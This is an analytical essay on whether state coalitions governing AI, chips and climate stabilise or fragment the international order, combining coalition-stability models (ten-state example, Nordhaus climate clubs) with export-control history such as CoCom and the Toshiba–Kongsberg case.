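# Whether technology coalitions stabilise or fragment the international order

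## What coalition governance is, and what would count as stability or fragmentation

In coalition governance, a group of states makes rules for a technology outside the institutions open to every state. Governments have long used it for weapons technology and trade, and since about 2019 for artificial intelligence (AI). Universal institutions such as the United Nations (UN) also work on many of the same subjects. Supporters of coalitions expect small groups to agree on working rules sooner and to take in other states later. Critics expect rival camps, each with its own rules and suppliers. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "stability" has at least three meanings in this debate.

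### The basic terms

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines a technology as transformative when it changes society in a way that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has at the time. The paper separates three levels of transformation. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but have few economic uses. Electricity is a "general purpose technology", with many uses and spillovers across industries. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed how people lived altogether. The level matters for coalitions because withholding a weapon affects other states' armies, while withholding a general purpose technology also affects their hospitals, banks and schools.

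The international order is the set of institutions, rules and settled expectations through which states deal with one another. An order can cover only part of the world, and a state can belong to more than one. *Bound to Fail* (Mearsheimer 2019) forecasts a common order for managing the world economy alongside two "bounded" orders, one led by China and one by the United States, for their security competition. If the forecast is right, states will split over some matters while still sharing rules on others.

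A coalition is any group of some but not all states that agrees to govern a technology together. The Group of Seven (G7), whose leaders adopted guiding principles on AI in 2023, is one. A club is a coalition that gives its members a benefit they can deny to outsiders. Members of a free-trade area, for instance, drop tariffs on each other's goods and keep them on everyone else's. A bloc is a coalition whose members may not, or in practice cannot, belong to a rival coalition. No state belonged to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, for example. A universal body, such as the UN, is an institution that any state may join.

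A plurilateral agreement covers some members of a wider organisation or of the international community, and often lets others join later. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one on government purchasing, which applies only to the WTO members that signed it or joined afterwards, according to USTR's *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*, a page by the US government's trade negotiators. The agreement is also a coalition and a club, since it gives firms from states outside it no right to bid. It is not a bloc, because its parties can still sign other procurement deals with anyone.

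### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether a supplier can keep non-payers out (excludability). A sandwich is rival and excludable. National defence is neither, because an army that protects one household also protects the neighbours, whether or not they paid. Goods that are neither rival nor excludable are called public goods, and they lead to free riding because each beneficiary would like the others to pay.

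Most goods lie somewhere in between. The economist James Buchanan wrote in 1965 that few goods, if any, "satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities*, 2023). He analysed goods that people can share up to a point and can stop others from using. The usual example is a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everybody's share of the bill but makes the water a little more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 10,000 a year to run, and each member imposes a crowding cost of 1 a year on every member. With *s* members, each one bears 10,000/*s* + *s*, which is 250 with fifty members, 200 with a hundred, and 250 with two hundred. The best number of members is a hundred, where the saving from one more member equals the extra crowding. (For a running cost *F* and a crowding cost *c*, the best number is √(*F*/*c*).) In Buchanan's full model, the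 members choose the size of the pool along with the number of members, since a bigger pool costs more and holds more people.

Technology coalitions supply both public goods and club goods. If a few governments pay for research into a dangerous flaw in AI systems and publish the fix, every state gains, including those that contributed nothing. If the same governments reserve advanced chips for one another, they supply a club good. Such a club gets crowded in a different way from the pool, because each new member is another place from which the technology can leak and another government to persuade.

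Two of Buchanan's assumptions about clubs fail for states. He assumes that people left out of one club can start another that is just as good, but a state outside a chip coalition cannot do this if the members own the only factories. He also assumes that clubs, such as those formed to share a swimming pool, do not harm each other, but a second coalition building military AI may well threaten the first. Separate coalitions can therefore be dangerous for states, even though separate clubs work well in his model.

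### Why governments turn to smaller groups

The WTO decides by consensus, so one member can stop a decision that nearly all the others want. In March 2026, at its ministerial conference in Yaoundé, India blocked an agreement on investment procedures that 131 members backed, 94 of them developing countries. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, by Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal in St. Martin News Network, calls the text modest because it dealt with transparency and paperwork, not market access or investor protection. The conference also deadlocked over extending a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which was almost the only decision of substance before ministers, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). Half a year later, Norway's ambassador described the members as stuck and frustrated and said he was "not really" optimistic,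 according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

Some WTO members have gone ahead with agreements that the whole membership has not approved. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network, explains that members may do this if they extend the benefits of their deal to everyone, but an exclusive agreement needs the consent of the whole membership before it can enter the WTO's rules. An agreement on electronic commerce failed to get that consent, so its 67 participants, about 40% of the membership, announced interim arrangements to run it among themselves. This got them past the veto but led to a dispute that had more to do with legitimacy than content, as Peter Ungphakorn reported in Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan had no problem with the substance,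 but objected that the group was using the WTO's director-general and staff without asking the other members. India warned of the precedent. The United States and Brazil also questioned the deal's status, although both normally support work among part of the membership.

These are trade cases, and AI has no equivalent treaty for anyone to block. For AI, the more common worry is that the need for consensus will weaken what countries agree to. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, see a danger that UN talks on AI will settle on only the minimum that every country can accept.

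Another reason for small groups is that few states have the money, expertise and chips that advanced AI needs. Chatham House put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected China's AI investment to reach $98 billion in 2025; together they outspend the rest of the world. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, complained of the same concentration of expertise and money at a conference in July 2026. Rules that leave out the states with the chips and laboratories would not bind the developers of the most capable systems.

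Distrust also pushes governments towards coalitions. In Chatham House's analysis, the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on companies it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Governments that cannot check what a rival is doing prefer to work with states they trust, or at least with states whose interests match their own, as in the US-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica.

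When two rivals hold most of the inputs, an effective group has to include both, but if neither trusts the other, the group that forms will include only one.

### Naím's case for the smallest effective group

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), but the practice dates back at least to 1975, when what became the G7 held its first summit. The best-known argument for it is Moisés Naím's 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, published in *Foreign Policy*, which he then edited. Naím wrote that large negotiations had produced almost nothing since the mid-1990s, and that governments should instead convene "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number and estimated it for each problem. Twenty economies accounted for 85% of world output, and twenty polluters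 for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. He put the number at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty.

Naím was too gloomy about big negotiations. Nearly every state adopted the Paris climate agreement six years after his essay, though it let each government set its own target. A deeper problem is that he counted the states that matter to an issue without showing that they would agree. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, collected the debate that followed his essay. Stephen Walt stressed that small groups can do little without agreement among the great powers, and Ian Bremmer doubted that any institution could fully handle the biggest problems without China, India, Russia and Brazil. The post added that small trade groups might become warring blocs.

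For the most advanced AI, Naím's method gives a very small number of states, perhaps two, plus the few places that make the chips. A coalition of the United States and its friends fails his test because it leaves out a state whose cooperation the problem requires. Many groups called "minilateral" are likewise just governments that get on with each other.

The standard objection to coalition governance is that outsiders have no voice. The figures usually cited for this come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body counted which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group. All 29 states in its Western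 group had joined at least one.

The count overstates the exclusion somewhat, because the sample omits a UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* replies more directly that G7 members naturally lead because AI has advanced furthest there. This explains the United States' role, but not why Italy takes part in every forum and China does not.

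Naím expected the complaint and proposed open membership, so that any country willing to follow the founders' rules could join. But countries that joined later would have had no say in writing those rules. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) records another defence of small groups, that an undemocratic climate deal is better than no deal. This is persuasive for the climate, because slower warming is a public good that benefits excluded states too. The argument is much weaker for club goods, because a deal among chip producers can leave the states outside it worse off than no deal would.

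Chinese institutions have also made this complaint. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, blames export controls for reducing the room for cooperation and asks for a framework centred on the UN. China has also proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Three meanings of stability

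Coalition stability means that no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Under the second condition, a coalition that outsiders are waiting to join counts as unstable, although most diplomats would call it a success. Rule stability means that states, firms and engineers face compatible and predictable rules across borders. Great-power stability means that rivalry between the strongest states does not move towards arms racing, crisis or war.

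A world can have one of these without the others. CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to Communist countries, lasted from 1949 until March 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. For most of that time, East and West traded under separate rules and raced to arm. CoCom's rules outlasted the committee itself, because its 17 members agreed when they closed it to keep using its control lists until they had a successor, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is that successor. Great-power stability can also improve while economies stay apart. Washington and Moscow signed major arms-control treaties in 1972, when they traded very little with each other.

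A coalition's long life is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, since members may stay because they would lose too much by leaving, or because no one has got round to dissolving it. Small technology groups, by contrast, tend to be too easy to end. Tanya Filer, in *The Era of Tech Minilaterals is Here*, found that many have no secretariat or common budget, which lets them act quickly but makes them fragile. One former official told her that "when leaders change we could just disappear".

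### Four signs of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of rules, supply chains or memberships into parts that do not fit together. Four things make it observable.

| Sign | What to look for | What points towards fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared membership | States that belong to both of two coalitions | Few or none, especially among the main technology producers |
| Compatibility of rules | Whether one product, test or licence satisfies both sets of rules | Firms must build or certify twice, or cannot obey both |
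| Trade and technology flows | Chips, software, data, investment and researchers moving between the groups | Flows between the groups fall while flows inside them hold up or grow |
| Exclusivity rules | Demands that members of one coalition stay out of another | Such a demand exists and members comply |

A large number of institutions does not by itself count as fragmentation. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and called the field fragmented. But a company may be able to satisfy forty instruments with a single set of procedures if they are compatible. Contradictions between instruments can split a market, even when there are only two. A set of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy, which specialists call a regime complex, is therefore not necessarily fragmented.

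Each of these signs can be misleading. The simplest measure of shared membership divides the number of states in both coalitions by the number in either, so two groups of twenty with five members in common score 5/35, or about 14%. This measure gives a state with no technology industry the same weight as one that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Written rules can differ even when regulators accept each other's tests. Trade between two groups may fall because of a war or recession unrelated to either coalition, so it needs to be compared with a baseline from before the coalitions formed.

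Exclusivity rules, which restrict members from joining other coalitions, come closest to showing that a coalition fragments the international order, because they turn it into a bloc. They are also the easiest rules to hide. A government that controls scarce chips can privately tell its partners which other coalitions it would object to them joining, and the only public sign may be that a state abandons its plans to join one.

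## Why states join a coalition, stay in it or leave

A government in a coalition can compare what it gets as a member with its outside option, which is what it would get if it left. Economists have studied this comparison most closely for climate treaties, where the outside option is attractive because a state that quits still benefits from the emission cuts that the other members pay for. The economists' models cover coalition stability but leave out armies and technical standards, so they give no direct evidence on rule stability or relations between great powers.

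### Internal and external stability

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two conditions to a 1983 study of price cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors. The firms in a cartel hold back production to keep the price up. A firm outside the cartel can sell as much as it likes at that price, so a member will leave unless its departure would lower the price too much.

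The same reasoning works for states. If *k* identical states form a coalition, each member gets M(*k*) and each outsider gets O(*k*). The coalition is internally stable if M(*k*) ≥ O(*k* − 1), because a member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition with one fewer member. It is externally stable if O(*k*) ≥ M(*k* + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining. Both comparisons assume that no other state joins or leaves in response.

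In the standard treaty model, governments first decide whether to join and then how much to do. Members choose their efforts as if they were a single country, while each outsider acts in its own interest. No higher authority can hold a sovereign state to a treaty, so a coalition will last only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

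According to Grabisch and colleagues, the founding papers of the early 1990s found that typically only two or three countries would join. Later work put the limit at four under a common set of assumptions, however many countries there were. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that treaties can do little to improve on states acting alone when many countries share the resource.

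### An illustration with ten states

An invented example shows why the numbers are small. Ten identical states each choose an effort *q*, such as spending on safety research that anyone can use. Each state's payoff is the total effort of all ten minus its own cost, *q*²/2.

For a state on its own, one more unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 and costs *q*, so it stops at *q* = 1. If all ten act alone, total effort is 10 and each state gets 9.5. In a coalition of *k* states, one more unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 to each of the *k* members, so every member chooses *q* = *k*. The members then supply *k*² between them and the outsiders supply 10 − *k*, which gives these payoffs:

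M(*k*) = *k*²/2 + 10 − *k*

O(*k*) = *k*² + 10 − *k* − 1/2

Substituting both into the internal stability condition and simplifying gives (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, which no coalition of more than three members satisfies.

| Members | Payoff of a member | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
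| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

When three of the ten states form a coalition, each member gets the same payoff whether it stays or leaves. Each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining, so they stay out. The coalition raises the ten states' combined payoff from 95 to 143, but full cooperation would raise it to 500.

The gain from leaving rises as the coalition grows because each member makes more effort in a larger group. When all ten states are members, each bears a cost of 50. A state that leaves cuts its cost to 0.5, saving 49.5, but total effort falls from 100 to 82, which reduces its benefit by 18. Its net gain is 31.5, while the net benefit to each of the nine remaining members falls from 50 to 41.5. The limit would still be three members in a world of two hundred states, because the number of states cancels out of the condition for staying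 in the coalition.

All this depends on what a departing state expects the others to do. Some economists assume that the whole coalition collapses as soon as one member leaves. The leaver would then get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so all ten would stay. But the other nine would have to carry out the threat to disband, which would reduce each one's payoff from 41.5 to 9.5.

Grabisch and colleagues also describe a middle view, in which a state considering leaving works out who would follow it. On this view, a coalition of eight can hold in the example if indifferent states stay. One departure would set off others until only five members remained, and the first state to leave would end up with 29.5, less than the 34 it had as a member. A coalition of all ten still fails because the departures would stop at eight members, and the first state to leave would gain by ending up with 65.5.

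### Broad or deep

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) starts from the problem of threats that nobody would want to carry out. He accepts a punishment as credible only if the states that must impose it would not rather agree to drop it. The more members a treaty has, the more they lose together by punishing one defector, so large treaties tend to fail this test. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation, or two hundred can manage it. But nearly universal cooperation holds only when the total gain from it is small.

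In *The Case of two Self-Enforcing International Agreements for Environmental Protection*, Osmani and Tol (2006) use Barrett's earlier model to calculate how many of ten countries would sign an agreement to cut pollution. When cutting pollution was cheap compared with its benefits, five signed. But countries would have done most of the cutting without an agreement, and full cooperation would have raised total welfare by less than 2%. When cutting was expensive, only two signed, although full cooperation would have roughly doubled welfare.

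Many governments will sign a declaration on AI if it requires little beyond what they already do, so a long list of members is weak evidence that a coalition changes anything.

Barrett also argues that free riding is a bigger obstacle than cheating. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a state that never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving will also deter cheating. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, like earlier work by other researchers, calls for separate incentives to join, to stay and to comply. Treating these separately is safer for technology coalitions, because models in Barrett's tradition assume that everyone can see immediately, and at no cost, how much each country is doing. A government can count a neighbour's power stations far more easily than it can check what a neighbour's AI laboratories are training.

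### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

A coalition can keep more members if it gives them a benefit that outsiders cannot have. In the ten-state example, this benefit, *b*, must be worth at least 31.5 to each state to keep all ten in. A benefit of 12 would keep seven members, and one of 24 would keep nine.

Suppose a rival club offers each of its members a benefit worth *r* without asking for any effort. If a state may belong to both, it gets 50 + *b* + *r* by staying in the first coalition and 81.5 + *r* by leaving it, so the rival's offer doesn't affect its choice. If the first coalition has an exclusivity rule, a state that stays must give up *r* and gets only 50 + *b*. The benefit *b* needed to keep every member then rises from 31.5 to 31.5 + *r*, or 41.5 if *r* is 10.

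An exclusivity rule thus makes a coalition harder to hold together, unless it also shrinks what the rival can offer. It may do so, since a rival coalition that few states dare to join has less to share. A coalition may also accept the added difficulty because it fears leaks more than departures. The US demand that its partners choose between AI coalitions needs one of these justifications, because the rule has no benefit in the simple model.

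The best-known attempt to estimate *b* concerns climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed that members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on the goods' carbon content, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus simulated the club with 15 regions, each of which joined only if doing so raised its own income. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. A coalition counted as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together, which is a stricter test than d'Aspremont's.

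In his example, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with a $25 carbon price and no tariffs, if the other rich countries were already in. It would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. If the club penalised outsiders with a 4% tariff, joining would instead make the United States $44.1 billion a year better off. About 70% of the change comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders, and that income disappears as they join.

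Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At the two lower prices, tariffs of about 2% were enough to bring in every region. At $50 a ton, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because a higher carbon price raises the cost of membership but not the penalty for staying out. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no such penalty, the coalition collapsed in every run.

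Some regions were much easier to recruit than others. Across the forty combinations that included a tariff, the European Union (EU) joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Regions with carbon-heavy economies were the least likely to join. Grabisch and colleagues review similar findings that large coalitions can form among unequal countries, but mainly by including countries that contribute little.

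Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would change trade law to forbid it. This is a large assumption, and he warned that the danger to the world trading system might outweigh the benefits. In *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), he extended the model over time and concluded that clubs could meet governments' climate goals if tariff penalties came with rapid progress in low-carbon technology. Cheaper clean technology helps because members give up less by joining.

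In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped the ban on retaliation and used a more detailed model of world trade. Every country still joined as long as the club's carbon price was not too high, and the highest price it could set depended on its founders. With the EU and the United States as founders, the limit was $53 a ton and global emissions fell by 18.6%. Adding China raised the limit to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. With the EU as the only founder, the cut was about a third of that ideal. However, the model assumes that the founders are committed, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting Washington and Beijing into the same club.

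They also tested ordinary carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon used in making them. Added to existing tariffs, these taxes delivered only 3.4% of the ideal cut. One reason is that their model bases the taxes on industry averages, so a foreign factory gains nothing by cutting its own emissions. *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma* notes that the EU intends its carbon border levy to encourage foreign producers to cut emissions, so this weakness may apply less to the EU levy. EU institutions have also repeatedly presented the levy as a way to get other countries to match their climate policies.

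Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, asked what a small club could do if most countries never became full members. In his design, a first tier sets its own carbon price and threatens tariffs on any country that does not adopt a fixed fraction of it. The United States and the EU form a stable first tier, and the others adopt 43% of its price. Global emission cuts reach 32% of the efficient level, compared with 9% under an ordinary club of the same two members and 7% with no cooperation. The first tier cuts more than an ordinary club would because its members know that their cuts will lead other countries to cut too.

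The result depends on the leaders keeping their demands just low enough to avoid a trade war. It also means that most of the world follows a rule it did not write. Iverson expects the charge of "neocolonial bullying" and replies that the followers gain most, because they get a safer climate at a lower cost. That argument holds only while the leaders supply something the followers also want.

Coalitions can use payments as well as threats. Dutta and Mateen (2025) found that a climate club has at most three members without payments, but half of all countries join if members may pay non-members. If non-members can pay too, full participation becomes possible. Nordhaus excluded payments because they lead to endless haggling. If three regions that decide by majority share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can then overturn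 that split. The disagreement is about bargaining rules, which are seldom firm in real coalitions.

The losses a country would face from leaving a coalition can keep it in, much as the benefits of staying do. Grabisch and colleagues found that charging a country for its exit can make the stable coalition larger. Technology coalitions don't need a treaty to set such a charge, because leaving would already hurt a member whose factories rely on its partners' machines and parts.

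### When two coalitions do better than one

The models so far allow only one coalition to form. In the ten-state example, though, three of the seven outsiders could form a second group. It would be as stable as the first, because the benefit of one more unit of effort is always 1, whatever other states do. The combined payoff of the ten states is 143 with one group of three, 191 with two and 239 with three, compared with 500 under full cooperation.

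With more than one coalition, stability also requires that no member would gain by switching to another. In the example with two groups, a state that switched would get 16 instead of 17.5, so none does. An article on the economics site VoxEU adds the condition that members do better together than with no coalition at all. It lists three conditions in total for one coalition and eight for two. The number rises steeply after that, which limits how many coalitions can coexist.

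*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) reaches a similar result for countries that deal with each other repeatedly. Two regional agreements can keep more countries cooperating than one global treaty, and can make every country better off.

Hagen and Eisenack (2014), in *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries*, found that two agreements produced more emissions cuts than one if each additional cut was assumed to be worth as much as the last. When additional cuts were worth less and less, the second agreement produced no further cuts. Unless the two groups' interests were exactly balanced, one group made all the cuts and the other benefited from them while acting as if its members had signed nothing.

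Osmani and Tol got mixed results, which depended on the number of countries and on costs. With ten countries and expensive pollution cuts, a second coalition raised total cuts by 34% and welfare by 26%. With twenty countries the gains were about 18% and 15%, and with a hundred they were about 1%. When pollution cuts were cheap, a second coalition slightly lowered welfare. (Their abstract says that two agreements work better when environmental damage is high, but in the simulations the gain appears when cutting pollution is expensive relative to its benefit.)

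According to the VoxEU article, the total number of countries matters. If three countries out of a hundred form a coalition, the other 97 face almost the same problem as before, and again only a few will join together. If three out of ten form one, a second coalition of three includes a large share of the remaining seven.

Few states matter for the most advanced AI, so in this respect it resembles the ten-country case. If two rival camps each paid for safety research and published it, they might well produce more of it than a single global body whose members were weakly committed. This is a reason not to treat every split into two coalitions as a loss. But in all these models the coalitions supply the same public good and, like Buchanan's clubs, do each other no harm. If each camp keeps its results to itself, the other gains nothing from them, and if the two arm against each other, more effort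 by each leaves both worse off.

### What carries over to chips and AI safety

Access to advanced chips is the kind of excludable benefit needed in the ten-state example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which a coalition would limit AI research and development, notes that Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. A coalition that includes Taiwan can offer its members a supply of chips that outsiders would struggle to replace.

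In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff makes the countries that charge it richer, so they are glad to carry out their threat to impose it. But when members of a chip club ban chip sales, their own companies lose customers. The club should therefore be better at keeping states that buy chips than states that sell them.

A chip club can be stable without making anyone safer, because its members would stay for the chips whether or not it improved safety. To improve safety, the club would have to make access to chips conditional on safety measures, much as Nordhaus's climate club makes free trade conditional on a carbon price.

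*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that safety itself invites free riding because it is hard to withhold from outsiders. The ten-state example fits quite well for ordinary safety research, where every contribution adds to the total.

A coalition of careful states gives its members little protection against a catastrophe that one careless project elsewhere could cause, because everyone's safety then depends on the least careful state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that the effect of coordination depends on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard.

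To apply this assumption to the example, suppose each state receives ten times the lowest effort made by any of the ten, minus its own cost as before. If all ten choose an effort of 10, each still gets 50. A state that drops to 1 now gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, because its carelessness removes its own protection. States therefore no longer gain by free riding, and the coalition needs no chips or tariffs to hold its members. But a coalition of nine is useless if the tenth state stays at 1. Each of the nine careful states would bear a cost of 50 for a benefit of 10, so they would do better to be careless too.

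Game theorists call this an assurance problem, meaning that each state will do its part if it is confident that the others will. The ordinary free-rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by defecting whatever the others do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a model that is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of its range and an assurance problem elsewhere. It also cites Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. Penalties and club benefits help in a prisoner's dilemma, while in an assurance problem states mostly need ways to check on each other. However, the second version of the example assumes that all ten states agree about the danger. One government that doubts the danger, or expects to win the race safely, is enough to undo the work of the rest.

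In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a shared threat, a climate tipping point, shrank the coalition and raised total emissions. The threat made regions more cautious, but it also made free riding more attractive, and the second effect was stronger. Their tipping point makes climate damage worse by a set proportion, which is much milder than the disasters that people fear from AI. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model, but he suggested that a coalition facing one might survive a single departure and still fail if several states moved at once.

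Cai and colleagues also compared penalties for outsiders with benefits for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. Both sustained coalitions of similar size. Penalties cut emissions more, but benefits left the regions better off overall. A technology coalition has plenty of such benefits to share, so it need not rely on penalties alone.

A state that leaves a coalition during a technology race can gain power as well as save money. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the objection that states will abandon AI agreements to get ahead. In its simple model of two major states or blocs, cooperation preserves the balance of power and avoids the major risks, while a race could end in catastrophe for both. An agreement in this model is most stable when defecting first adds least to a state's chances of winning. Climate models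 have no equivalent of this first-mover advantage, because when one country defects, the others lose some money but not their security. A state that fears being left behind in AI may quit first, even if it would have preferred to stay.

The models also assume that governments consistently try to maximise national income. Nordhaus says he ignores ideology, party politics and short-sightedness. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that elections can likewise bring in leaders who put competitiveness before cooperation on safety. A coalition that passes both stability tests in the models can therefore still lose a member after an election.

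Finally, members of climate coalitions want every state to join, but members of technology coalitions often do not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could improve a rival's AI capabilities or expose sensitive technology. External stability concerns only whether outsiders want to join, so it determines membership only when any state may join. A chip club is closer to the other models Osmani and Tol mention, in which a coalition forms only if all its members agree. Climate coalitions stay small because outsiders prefer to stay out, but a chip club may be just as small even when outsiders want to join.

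## Coalitions that deny technology to rivals

Some coalitions aim to keep a technology away from another state. The best known is CoCom, the West's export-control committee during the Cold War. Since 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have worked together more loosely to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. The members of such coalitions are mostly sellers of the technology, and sellers are the hardest states to keep in a coalition, so denial is a hard test of coalition stability. Denial also matters for great-power stability, because the target can usually withhold something in return.

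### How denial works

To deny a technology to a rival, a coalition needs a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that the rival can't easily buy elsewhere if they refuse to sell. The supply chain for advanced chips has several. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it shares the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with two Japanese firms. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

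The states that host the suppliers then agree on a list of controlled goods, usually with a technical threshold such as a chip's processing power. Exporters lose ordinary civilian business if the threshold is low, but a high one lets the rival buy something almost as good, and suppliers can design products to fall just below it, as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did for China after 2022. Companies need a licence from their own government to export anything on the list, so a member that grants licences leniently can take business from a stricter one.

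Officials also have to stop diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country passes the goods on to the target. Chips are hard to police because they are small, and a customer can also rent them over the internet without moving them. Meanwhile the target tries to make the product itself or find another seller, and it may retaliate by withholding something the coalition needs.

People disagree about whether denying technology to a rival is worthwhile because the answer depends on when the technology matters most. Suppose a country would take fifteen years to build a machine for itself if it could keep buying from abroad, but only eight if foreign supplies stopped, because its companies would have to buy the domestic version. Denial would leave the country without the machine for eight years, but the suppliers would lose their leverage seven years earlier than if they had kept selling.

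### CoCom

CoCom had no treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls it an informal organisation. Its members kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell something on the lists could request an exception, which any other member could block.

Washington paid for some of this cooperation with aid, a benefit that a club can withhold. A 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The members also gave up little trade. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* notes that the Soviet Union and China had largely isolated their economies from the West by choice.

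Members complied less when they cared about the trade. During the Korean War they set up a sister committee, ChinCom, with tighter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes ChinCom as a punitive embargo, whereas CoCom served a long competition with another superpower. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the other members followed.

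The worst quarrel came in 1982, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas and the equipment orders, but the Reagan administration wanted to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland and worried about Europe's dependence on Soviet gas. It had already barred American firms from supplying the pipeline, and in June it extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies that made turbines under American licences. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the ban in November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

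CoCom had never agreed to embargo this equipment, so the episode is better evidence about one member imposing its own list than about the committee. The committee continued to work. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, its ministers began a full review of the industrial list in 1982 and called for national controls of "equal effectiveness", including controls on re-exports from third countries. They met again in 1983.

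Enforcement remained uneven, as the Toshiba–Kongsberg case soon showed. According to the political scientist Mastanduno (2025), US intelligence analysts found in 1987 that Soviet submarines had advanced propellers that made them much harder to track. Investigators traced the propellers to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines had left Japan several years earlier with export papers that described them as simpler models. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) treated the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings.

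After the breach by two allied companies, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The economist Bown (2023) recounts that lawmakers called for a ban on imports from both companies, and that some wanted to go after the Japanese government as well. The law that Reagan signed in August 1988 punished the two firms, but less harshly. According to Almendron's reprint of Bown's essay, *The Return of Export Controls*, the law also began to remove restrictions that only the United States applied. This moved American rules closer to the common list.

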